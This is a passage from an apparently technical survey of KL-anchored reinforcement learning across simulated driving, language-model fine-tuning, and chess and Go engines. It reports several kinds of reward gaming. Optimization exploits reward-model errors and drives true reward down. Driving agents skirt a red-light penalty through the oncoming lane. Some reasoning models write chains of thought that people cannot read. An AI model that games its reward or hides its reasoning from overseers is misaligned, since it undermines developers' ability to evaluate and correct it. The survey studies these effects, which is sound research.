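SMART's low success rate exaggerates how badly it drives. It fails on 34.6% of trips, but collisions and leaving the road account for at most 5.5 percentage points of that, so most of its failures are trips that didn't reach the destination. Chang and colleagues describe this type of model as using the road layout and past movement, without being told the destination. Some of the failures may therefore be sensible trips to somewhere else, which makes the at-fault collision rate a fairer comparison.

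The 30-minute imitation model succeeded in 37% of trips, and the agent anchored to it succeeded in 96.8%. The 30-hour model succeeded in 67%, and its agent in 97.6%. By the success-rate bound from the theory section, these gains require the agents to diverge from their anchors by at least 0.83 and 0.31 nats per trip, respectively. An average trip has 64 decisions, so these minimums equal about 0.013 and 0.005 nats per decision.

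The actual divergence may be much larger, but Cornelisse and colleagues did track the anchor-to-agent divergence during training. It stayed small for the anchored agent and kept growing for the unanchored one, although both learned to reach their goals about equally well. The 2024 study found the same pattern. Most of the unanchored agent's departure from human behavior therefore did not improve its success rate.

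Staying near the anchor doesn't fully explain why the agents drive like people, because the 30-minute anchor is a poor model of human driving. Its cross-entropy on new recordings was 5.27, compared with 1.27 for the 30-hour anchor, which puts it about 4 nats per decision further from human driving if both figures are in nats. Yet the agents anchored to the two models had similar at-fault collision rates and realism scores. The reward and the simulator's physics seem to have corrected much of what the 30-minute anchor got wrong.

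The figure of 30 minutes also understates how much the agents relied on recorded traffic. Self-play took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and each destination was one a real road user had reached. When self-play used only ten scenes, the agent with the 30-minute anchor had an at-fault collision rate of 14%. Maps and starting positions mattered more for safety than extra hours of human driving did, and they are much cheaper to collect than demonstrations.

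### What staying close costs

The anchored agent takes longer to arrive, averaging 6.4 seconds (64 decisions) per trip compared with 3.8 seconds (38 decisions) for the unanchored agent. The recorded drivers had up to nine seconds for the same trips, so the anchored agent probably still drives faster than they did.

The unanchored agent hurries because training discounts future reward by 1% per decision. A reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 after 38 decisions and 0.53 after 64. The anchored agent therefore earns nearly a quarter less discounted reward, which is what training maximizes, even though it succeeds just as often. Most people would not count this as a loss, since they want to arrive on time, not as fast as physically possible.

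The slower pace accounts for much of the increase in human-likeness. The average error along the route, which is how far the agent is ahead of or behind the recorded driver, falls from 13.3 to 5.6 meters, and the sideways error falls from 2.4 to 1.3 meters. In videos, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored agents leave larger gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections.

The increase in off-road driving is a drawback. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that the off-road rate rises as the penalty gets stronger, because the agent copies some of the imitation model's mistakes.

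### Why the most realistic model is not the safest

Anchoring the agent to 30 minutes of human driving raised its realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. SMART scored 0.755, but its at-fault collision rate was more than twice that of the agent anchored to 30 minutes of data.

This is possible because collisions are rare and affect the score very little. A model that crashes in 2% of its simulated runs assigns 98% probability to the crash-free outcome in the recording. Reducing the crash rate to 0.6% raises that probability to 99.4%, a gain of 0.014 in one of nine components. Matching human speeds and accelerations more closely can easily raise the score more. SMART learned to match them directly from millions of recorded movements, but those recordings contain few examples of drivers escaping danger.

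Safe driving can even lower the score. Sensor errors make some recorded cars appear to overlap another vehicle or touch the edge of the road. The score counts these apparent crashes as correct, and Chang and colleagues show examples in which an agent scores poorly for avoiding them. In another of their examples, the recorded driver turned into a parking lot and the agent continued along the road. The agent got a low score for its use of the map, although it had made no error.

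The realism score therefore measures similarity to recordings. It can't replace a separate count of crashes, and a low crash rate doesn't show that an agent drives like a person.

### What replayed traffic leaves open

Replayed cars don't react, so they can't brake for the agent or take advantage of its caution. The test also favors agents with human timing. The recorded driver didn't crash, so the other cars leave a gap wherever that driver was at each moment. An agent that follows the same path at about the same pace stays in that gap, even if it would handle reacting drivers badly.

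Two other results suggest that this matters. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly in replayed traffic. These agents had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3% in replayed traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2% among copies of themselves. The researchers also tested agents in 200 difficult scenes, the ones where the recorded paths crossed most often. When the other cars followed simple rules and braked to keep a safe distance, the unanchored agent had an at-fault collision rate of 3.8%. Agents with anchors from at least 30 minutes of driving had rates of 2.2 to 3.6%, so the benefit of anchoring ranged from substantial to almost nothing.

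In the same difficult scenes with replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rates of these anchored agents rose to between 2.1 and 2.8%, compared with 4.9% for the unanchored agent and 2.7% for SMART. The anchored agents' lead over SMART in at-fault collisions had nearly disappeared, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that their agents kept their lead by the same margins.

No people took part in any of these tests. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality to test whether drivers can predict what an agent will do. The results also don't show that an anchored agent can drive better than people. The human drivers almost never crashed in their nine-second recordings, so the large gains are over imitation models that drove much worse than the people they copied.

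### Natural driving without human data

Some researchers avoid using an anchor. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such a penalty ties agents to recorded driving and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. The alternative is to include more of what people expect from a driver in the reward.

The best-known example is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator. It rewarded agents for reaching their destination and for staying centered in the lane and aligned with it, and penalized them for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and accelerating too hard. Each simulated driver had different weights for these terms, so some were cautious and others aggressive. Some drivers were also temporarily blind to other vehicles or braked without warning,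 which taught the rest not to depend on cooperation.

The resulting policy was very safe in simulation. When it drove among copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings, where the cars around it were rule-based. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of these were both the policy's fault and avoidable.

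Its realism score was 0.62, higher than those of several imitation models but lower than those of the anchored agents in the other studies. These comparisons are rough because the tests differed in which road users the agents controlled and what the agents knew about destinations. Two points of the 0.62 came from adding small random errors to the simulated positions to mimic sensor noise, which is further evidence that the score partly measures how closely a simulation matches the recording equipment's noise.

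GIGAFLOW shows that self-play can produce safe driving without an anchor, but whether it also produces human conventions seems to depend on the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a model about a tenth of the size and no penalty for crossing yield lines. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car arriving from a side road with a yield line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the yield lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one encounter. The agents had settled who goes first without using the human rule, so a person who relied on having the right of way could easily misjudge them.

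The agents also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. At some red lights, they drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line itself. Sisask and colleagues expect a better penalty to fix this. They have not found a general rule for judging whether a car yielded properly, so they suggest learning this from human driving, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

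## Language models: reward gained against distance from the starting model

Language models are trained on far more human behavior than the half hour of driving used to build the anchor policy for the simulated cars. A model first learns to imitate a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, by predicting the next token. Developers then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward on particular tasks. Researchers call the model from just before reinforcement learning the reference model, and it serves as the anchor policy.

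Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, describe two ways to set up the anchored objective. The first treats a whole answer as one action, with a penalty based on how likely the trained model and the starting model are to write that answer. The second treats every token as an action with its own penalty, and gives the reward after the last token. The two give the same total if training doesn't discount later rewards.

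The reference model only roughly approximates how people write, and it does so less closely when developers have trained it on the output of other models as well as on human writing. Many experiments start from a model already tuned to follow instructions, so a small divergence shows only that the new model still writes like that tuned model. Researchers rarely measure the distance from fresh human writing.

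### True reward rises and then falls

Many tasks, such as giving helpful advice, have no automatic score. Developers therefore train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes, and training that pushes hard for high scores tends to exploit them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a language model's reward changes with its distance from the starting model. The starting models were close to human behavior by current standards, because the last step of their training was to imitate answers that people had written. Human ratings of every new answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized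 the language models against these smaller ones.

Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's true reward to zero. The true reward then followed these formulas:

*best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)*

*reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)*

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The α × d part grows with the square root of the divergence, as in the theory section. The β part is the loss from optimizing an imperfect reward, and it eventually exceeds the gain. By these formulas, true reward falls back to its starting level at four times the divergence where it peaks for best-of-n sampling, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

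Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted new results up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, because its slope is infinite there.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. Staying near the reference model keeps answers in the range where the reward model is reliable, much as the anchor in Hanabi protected the network that predicted hidden cards. Random errors in the reward model don't explain the decline. They direct some of the optimization toward answers that scored well by chance, but under ordinary assumptions about the noise, true reward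 should still keep rising.

Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true reward that training could reach. A larger language model made little difference. True reward peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same true reward. Two models at the same KL distance can therefore have been optimized by very different amounts. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting reward, and that small, well-aimed changes can alter its behavior a lot.

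An explicit KL penalty didn't help in their experiments. It made training stop earlier on the same curve of true reward against divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgments were used as a proxy for true reward. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law.

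### Penalties that work and penalties that don't

In mathematics, a program can check a final answer against the known one, so training doesn't need a fallible reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. With a stronger penalty, the model reached the same training reward at a lower divergence. Gao and colleagues had also found that their penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given divergence, but true reward didn't rise with it. When a program checks the answers, the score is much closer to what the developers want, so reaching the same score at a lower divergence is a real improvement. The result also means that some of the divergence in training with a weak penalty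 adds no reward.

Some penalties fail to hold the model near its anchor because of an easy mistake in the code. Training depends on calculating how a small change to the model would change its divergence. The mistake is to estimate the divergence from sampled answers and differentiate that estimate, without accounting for how the change also affects which answers the model samples. What remains averages to zero, so the penalty only adds random noise.

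A second popular estimate does restrain the model, but it penalizes the divergence from anchor to agent, when developers meant to penalize the divergence from agent to anchor. Tang and Munos found such errors in widely used open-source projects and in the pseudocode of influential papers. As expected, the direction of the divergence mattered only when the model was far from its anchor.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that KL penalty settings with a correct gradient produced better models, both on tasks like those in training and on different ones. Reports that the penalty does or doesn't help are therefore hard to interpret unless they describe how the researchers implemented it.

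### Anchors that move

Keeping a model close to a fixed starting model can also limit how much it improves. The common algorithm PPO uses a KL penalty to keep a language model near the starting model, and also limits how far each update can move it from its latest version. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these two restraints conflict more as the model moves away from the starting model. They use a single KL penalty, applying a share α of it to distance from the starting model and the rest to distance from the latest version.

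They tested this on requests for help, using a starting model with 7 billion parameters and a larger model as the judge.

| Training method | Average reward | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% |
| PPO with the split penalty | 9.52 | 88.4% |
| PPO with the split penalty and limited updates | 9.58 | 90.4% |

Choosing the best of nine samples gives a 90% win rate over the starting model while staying fairly close to it, at a distance of about 1.3 nats per answer. This assumes that the judge ranks answers the same way as the score used to choose them.

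He and colleagues also built a simpler training method on the same idea, and it outperforms the standard methods in their plots of reward against KL. But the KL plotted for the new method is the weighted mix of distances from the starting model and from the latest version. A model is always close to its latest version, so the plots don't show that the method earns more reward per nat of distance from the starting model.

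The formula for the split penalty also suggests that it keeps the model less close to the starting model than its settings imply. Each round keeps a share 1 − α of the change in log probabilities made so far and adds the reward divided by λ. If every round reached its exact solution, the model would converge to the exponential tilt of the starting model with a penalty weight of α × λ. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, which both appear in the tests, this weight is 0.005, a tenth of the nominal weight.

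If α is zero, nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, and the tilt keeps growing. He and colleagues found that this made the model write needlessly long answers, 8% of which lacked the token that marks the end.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because in long runs the KL penalty gradually came to dominate and the model almost stopped changing. Each stage then stays near the previous one, but nothing limits the total distance from the original model. For repeated rounds of training, Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots of the KL divergences add up. On that assumption, ten stages of 1 nat each would leave a model 100 nats from where it began.

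### Small per token, large per answer

Many recent training recipes for verifiable problems omit the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* reports the usual argument for this, that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. The measured drift looks small at first.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems using either reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, or supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate correct solutions from a larger model. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%, and the better fine-tuned version reached 49.8%.

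| Training and type of task | Divergence per token | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning tasks | 0.084 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning, other tasks | 0.019 | 19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, reasoning tasks | 0.372 | 372 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, other tasks | 0.283 | 283 |

Reinforcement learning gained more accuracy with less than a quarter of the divergence. Preference training can produce a similar amount of drift. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that divergence on an information-extraction task, averaged over eight training runs, rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token and then leveled off.

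These per-token figures add up to a large divergence over a full answer. On the 2024 AIME, a high school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 13.0% to 55.7%. By the success-rate bound, this gain requires at least 0.51 nats per answer. At 0.084 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has about 84 nats, more than 150 times the minimum. An ideal observer who knew both models could tell them apart at odds of 1,000 to 1 after about 80 tokens.

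Whether the trained model has stayed close to the starting model depends on whether closeness is measured over single tokens or full answers. It usually chooses its next token much as the starting model would, but the starting model would be extremely unlikely to produce the same full answer. The gap between the minimum and the measured divergence suggests that most of the drift isn't needed for the gain in accuracy, though a neural network may have no practical way to reach the minimum.

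### The tokens that carry the gain

Reinforcement learning can leave a model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged at most points in an answer. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which restrains the model more. At each token in answers written by the trained models, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trained and starting models' next-token probabilities. The divergence was near zero for more than 83% of tokens under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at a much larger share of tokens. *SRFT* (2025) found the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a 7-billion-parameter model.

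They then tested whether the few large changes explained the gain. While one model wrote an answer, they let the other choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The counts below exclude cases where both chose the same token.

| Test on AIME 2024 | Accuracy before | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's choices put into the starting model's answers | 8.2% | 38 (3.9%) | over 25% |
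| Starting model's choices put into SimpleRL's answers | 25.5% | 29 (5%) | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's choices put into the starting model's answers | 8.2% | 280 (7.8%) | over 44% |
| Starting model's choices put into DAPO's answers | 44.8% | 173 (10.1%) | under 8.5% |

Changing at most about one token in ten created or erased nearly the whole gain. This is strong evidence for the correction hypothesis, since the starting model could write most of a correct solution itself. The test doesn't show that the starting model could have found the corrections, because it used the trained model to choose where to make them and what to write. The number of corrections grew with the gain. DAPO needed seven times as many as SimpleRL, partly because its answers were longer.

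Most of the tokens newly favored after training were already plausible under the starting model. Where the two models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly shifted words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "But" and "So".

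Rare choices may still account for much of the divergence. Under DAPO, about 5% of the trained model's most likely tokens at these points had a probability below 1% in the starting model. If the 280 changed tokens are typical, that is about 14 per answer. If the trained model always chose them, those tokens alone would add at least 64 nats. Meng and colleagues suspect that promoting rare tokens matters for accuracy, because it happened more often in the stronger models.

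### Why training stays close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can keep a model near its starting point even when the training objective doesn't require it. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a different correct answer 3% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Because it learns from its own attempts, it samples the common correct answer ten times as often as the rarer one and reinforces it ten times as often. If the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their proportions, the model ends up 1.1 nats from where it began. If the model instead learns to perfectly copy a teacher that always gives the rarer answer, it ends up 3.5 nats away with the same accuracy.

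Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) call this tendency to find nearby solutions "RL's Razor", which is also the title of their paper. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them.

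The researchers used a small image task to study why training on a new task makes a network forget old ones. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any odd label counted as correct for an odd digit, and any even label for an even one, so the task had many perfect solutions. They then tested how much the network had forgotten about recognizing clothes. Its divergence from the starting model, measured on the digit task, predicted 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

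Supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set of fully correct labels was closest to the original network's outputs, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. They also tested a method that trains a model only on its own correct answers, without making wrong answers less likely. It kept the model as close to its starting point as ordinary reinforcement learning did, because the model was still learning from its own output.

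Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of the principle for success-or-failure rewards, in which training converges on the perfect policy closest to the starting model. But the proof assumes that the policies a model can represent form a convex set, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In Dymetman's toy language, for example, the trained model ended up far from the closest perfect policy. The evidence also comes from fairly small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the principle holds for the largest ones.

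Staying closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does is also a modest standard. Huan and colleagues' model was much closer than their fine-tuned version, but it was still tens of nats away over a long answer.

### New answers, or rare answers made common

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) separates the goal of earning more of the task's reward from the goal of sharpening the model's existing preferences, both of which fit the same anchored objective.

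*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared trained models with their starting models over many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given enough attempts. Wu and colleagues' count, described in the theory section, is consistent with this, since the problems their model could no longer solve after training outnumbered the ones it could newly solve.

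Both results can hold at once. Suppose a starting model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 99% of the time and the second once in 10,000 attempts. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 49.5%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the starting model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model has a 5% chance of solving the second.

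The usual penalty barely discourages this loss. Cutting the success rate on the second problem from 1% to 0.01% requires an agent-to-anchor divergence of only 0.009 nats, and losing the solution completely requires only 0.010. In the anchor-to-agent direction, the same cut requires 0.036 nats, and losing the solution completely makes the divergence infinite. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) therefore recommends the anchor-to-agent direction, which works like continuing to train the model on what it could already do. Video PreTraining used the same direction to protect its agent's skills in Minecraft.

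The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models hadn't trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wide range of problems, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. They reported that the trained model beat its starting model whether the two were given few attempts per problem or many, and that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed every time.

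Practice on easier problems could explain this. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and the starting model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will succeed about once in 3 million attempts, too rarely to learn from its own successes. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it will solve the hard problem on about a third of its attempts. Its total divergence from the starting model over the five steps will be about 9.5 nats.

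Training can also start from very little reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that writes programs in Dafny, a language with built-in checks for correctness. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. But the score included partial credit for intermediate stages, and according to the paper, a higher score doesn't by itself establish a better ability to verify programs.

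The dispute matters less for divergence than it might seem. If a starting model fails a problem 1,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%. Raising that rate from 0.3% to 90% requires at least 4.9 nats of divergence per answer. Starting from one in a million, the minimum is 12.1 nats. Both are small compared with the 84 nats in the earlier example. A model can therefore learn to solve problems that looked impossible for its starting model without moving further from it than ordinary training already does. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that training only makes rare answers common, that doesn't keep the model close to its starting point, because most of the measured drift isn't needed for accuracy.

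### Reasoning that people find hard to read

Models depart most clearly from human writing in the reasoning they write before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so reasoning that people can follow earns no extra reward.

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of human-readable reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This reduced performance only slightly, so most of the gain evidently didn't depend on mixing languages.

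Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models. Many of them, though not the Claude models, wrote reasoning that neither people nor other models could easily follow, then gave a readable answer. When Jose made models answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped them answer correctly. But when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be correct than its more readable ones.

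These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that training mostly promotes tokens that were already plausible under the starting model. The way researchers measure the change may explain part of the conflict. Meng and colleagues compared the two models at each point in text that the trained model had already written. If that text has drifted into shorthand or a second language, the starting model will predict more of the same, so the divergence on the following tokens will be small, even though a person would still find all of it strange. The divergence comes mainly from the step into the unfamiliar style, as with an odd chess opening that leads to natural moves, so the average per token can be low even when that step is very unlikely under the starting model.

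## How far the strongest agents move from human play when nothing holds them

Language models trained without a penalty still start from a model of human writing, but nothing in the training of the best self-play programs for chess and Go favors human moves. These programs are stronger than any person, and researchers have measured how often they choose the same move as a person. If superhuman strength depends on moves that people would almost never play, the programs should match human moves less often as they get stronger.

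### How often unanchored programs match human moves

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go starting from random play, without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to imitate amateur games. The imitation network predicted 54.3% of professional moves. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of training, and a version twice as deep predicted 51.3% after 40 days.

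The difference in strength was much larger. AlphaGo Zero beat the imitation-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The deeper version of AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that earlier AlphaGo.

Jacob and colleagues ran a similar test on KataGo, and the original Maia paper tested two chess engines. The chess figures in this table are for players rated 1900.

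| Program | Human moves matched | Imitation model on the same moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20-block network | 49.0% | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-block network | 51.3% | 54.3% |
| KataGo, small network | about 35% | 57.8% |
| KataGo, two larger networks | about 43% each | 57.8% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 52.9% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 41.1% | 52.9% |

In these tests, every program matches fewer human moves than the imitation model does, but the gap doesn't keep growing as the programs get stronger. Jacob and colleagues describe the three KataGo networks as ranging from upper-amateur to superhuman strength, and the match rate rises and then stays level over that range. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the best match rate of successive Leela versions climbs from 26.3% for a weak one to 46.0% for the strongest. Stockfish's rate hardly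 changes between search depths of 11 and 15, although its strength differs a lot.

AlphaGo Zero's figures need two corrections, which have opposite effects. First, the figures are for its network choosing moves without search. The deeper network had an Elo of only 3,055 when it played that way, below the AlphaGo that beat Lee, so 51.3% isn't the match rate of the program rated 5,185. Second, the imitation network had learned from amateurs. The network that Jacob and colleagues trained on professional games matched 57.8% of moves, though on different test games, so 54.3% probably understates how well imitation can do.

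AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the winners of professional games better than the imitation network did (a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207), even though it was worse at predicting the players' moves.

### Differences that don't affect the result

A lower match rate shows that a program departs from human play, but not that it must do so to play better. When two moves are equally good, nothing in self-play favors the one people prefer. Suppose half of all positions contain two equally good moves, and people choose the first of them 80% of the time. In those positions, a program that always plays the first move matches people 80% of the time, while one that settles on one of the two by chance matches them 50% of the time on average. The second program's overall match rate is 15 points lower, though it is no stronger. The gap between KataGo's larger networks and the imitation model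 is about the same size.

An anchor would remove this kind of difference without reducing performance, because the exponential tilt leaves the odds between equally good moves unchanged. Self-play agents in Diplomacy and driving also moved far from human play in ways that improved their performance little or not at all.

Exact ties are too rare to explain the whole gap. *London Calling* (2018), a blog post about modeling chess decisions, reports that engine evaluations give a unique best move in just over 90% of positions. But an engine can rank a move first by a hundredth of a pawn, which hardly matters. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) fits a curve relating engine evaluations to results in 10,317 tournament games between people. By that curve, a hundredth of a pawn in a level position is worth about 0.2 percentage points of expected score. With a penalty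 weight of 0.1, a difference that small would change the odds between two moves by only 2%.

Strong engines also disagree with each other. In the Maia paper's tests, the strongest Leela chose the same move as the deepest Stockfish in 47% of positions, and the same move as Maia1900, a model of club players, in 63%. Leela may match Maia more often partly because Maia uses Leela's network design. Still, Leela and Stockfish disagree on about half of their moves, so there is more than one way to play strongly.

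The 63% also helps explain why Leela matched only 46% of real players' moves. Individual players vary, and Maia's preferred move averages out much of that variation.

The same paper contains evidence that harmless preferences don't explain the whole gap. If they did, Maia's advantage over Leela in predicting human moves should disappear in positions where one move is much better than the rest, but it stays about the same. People sometimes miss the best move in those positions, and Maia predicts their errors better than Leela does. So part of the gap exists because engines don't make human mistakes, as the correction hypothesis implies.

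Regan and colleagues come closest to showing which differences matter for winning and which don't. Blunders are one that does. In positions that an engine rates as equally good for them, people score 2 to 3% less when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's, because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. This loss doesn't occur in games between engines.

People steer toward forcing positions, where only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage, while engines playing alone keep more options open. This difference seems not to affect playing strength. Regan and colleagues studied tournaments from 2005 to 2008 in which people could consult engines but made the final choice themselves. Counting only the first 60 moves of each game, their model rated the play in the finals at 3,112, a superhuman level, compared with 3,056 for engines alone in the same period.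 Yet the human-engine teams' games were clearly more forcing than the engines' games, and close to ordinary human games in this respect.

That is only one trait, though. The teams also often used several engines at once, which could have made up for a small loss of strength from playing in a human style. That trait also doesn't show how many individual moves the teams would have shared with unaided players.

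Some departures from human play may well be necessary. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that professionals commonly play, but it later came to play previously unknown variations more often. It was worse at predicting human moves but stronger at the game, which Silver and colleagues saw as a sign that its strategy might be "qualitatively different" from human play. They didn't test whether the new variations made it stronger. An experiment could put the familiar sequences back and measure how much playing strength is lost, much as researchers did with individual tokens in language models.

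### What a few engine moves are worth

Cheating at chess is close to the reverse experiment, since a player who secretly consults an engine adds a few superhuman moves to an otherwise human game. Cheating is common. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026).

Keren estimated the effect by simulating games between two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500. White received a limited number of moves from Stockfish at its full strength of 3190. The Elo gains below are converted from the scores.

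| Full-strength moves per game | White's average score | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | – |
| 1, at a well-chosen moment | 0.67 | 116 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 203 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 294 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 395 |
| Up to 5, at random moments | 0.585 | 53 |

Four well-timed moves add more than seven times as much Elo as five random ones. If White makes 40 moves in a game, the weaker player still chooses 36 of them, so replacing one move in ten is enough to gain almost 400 points. Replacing about one token in ten had a similarly large effect on the accuracy of language models. Both results support the correction hypothesis.

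People would gain less from engine moves than these simulated players. Keren compared human games with engine games, found that people turn good positions into wins less reliably, and suggested subtracting about 0.08 from the scores. With that correction, one engine move would add about 55 Elo and four would add about 270.

The simulation doesn't test the departure hypothesis, because a 1500-rated player who gains 400 points is still an ordinary club player. The best players make fewer and smaller errors, so each corrected move should help them less. Keren also didn't measure how likely a 1500-rated person would have been to find the replacement moves without help, so the divergence those moves add is unknown.

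### Detecting play that fits an engine too well

The statistical screening of chess games gives another way to measure how superhuman play differs from human play. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's model estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. Its inputs are an engine's values for the moves and a few numbers describing the player's skill, as explained in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, a talk on the method. The model has no information about the pieces or the board. Its basic equation is

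*p(i) = p(1)^exp((δ(i)/s)^c)*

Here p(1) is the probability of the engine's first choice, δ(i) is how much worse move i is, and s and c describe the player's skill. If there are only two legal moves and δ equals s for the worse one, the model gives the better move a probability of 67%. For a player with half that s and a c of 0.5, the same δ gives a probability of 73%.

Adding up p(1) over all of a player's positions gives the number of times the player is expected to agree with the engine. Screening compares this with the actual number, and also compares the expected and actual average loss per move. These comparisons allow for the difficulty of the positions, which matters because even honest players often agree with an engine when only one move is sensible.

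For the games between human-computer teams, Regan and colleagues project that a player rated 2500 would choose the engine's first move 54.9% of the time, and a player rated 3050 would do so 65.7% of the time. Over 300 moves, or about nine games, the standard deviation of this rate due to chance is roughly 2.9 percentage points. A 2500-rated player who matched the engine 65.7% of the time would be almost four standard deviations above expectation.

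Estimates from a single event are much less certain. The same talk puts Anatoly Karpov's play in one tournament at 2625, give or take 155, and Mikhail Tal's at 2730, give or take 185.

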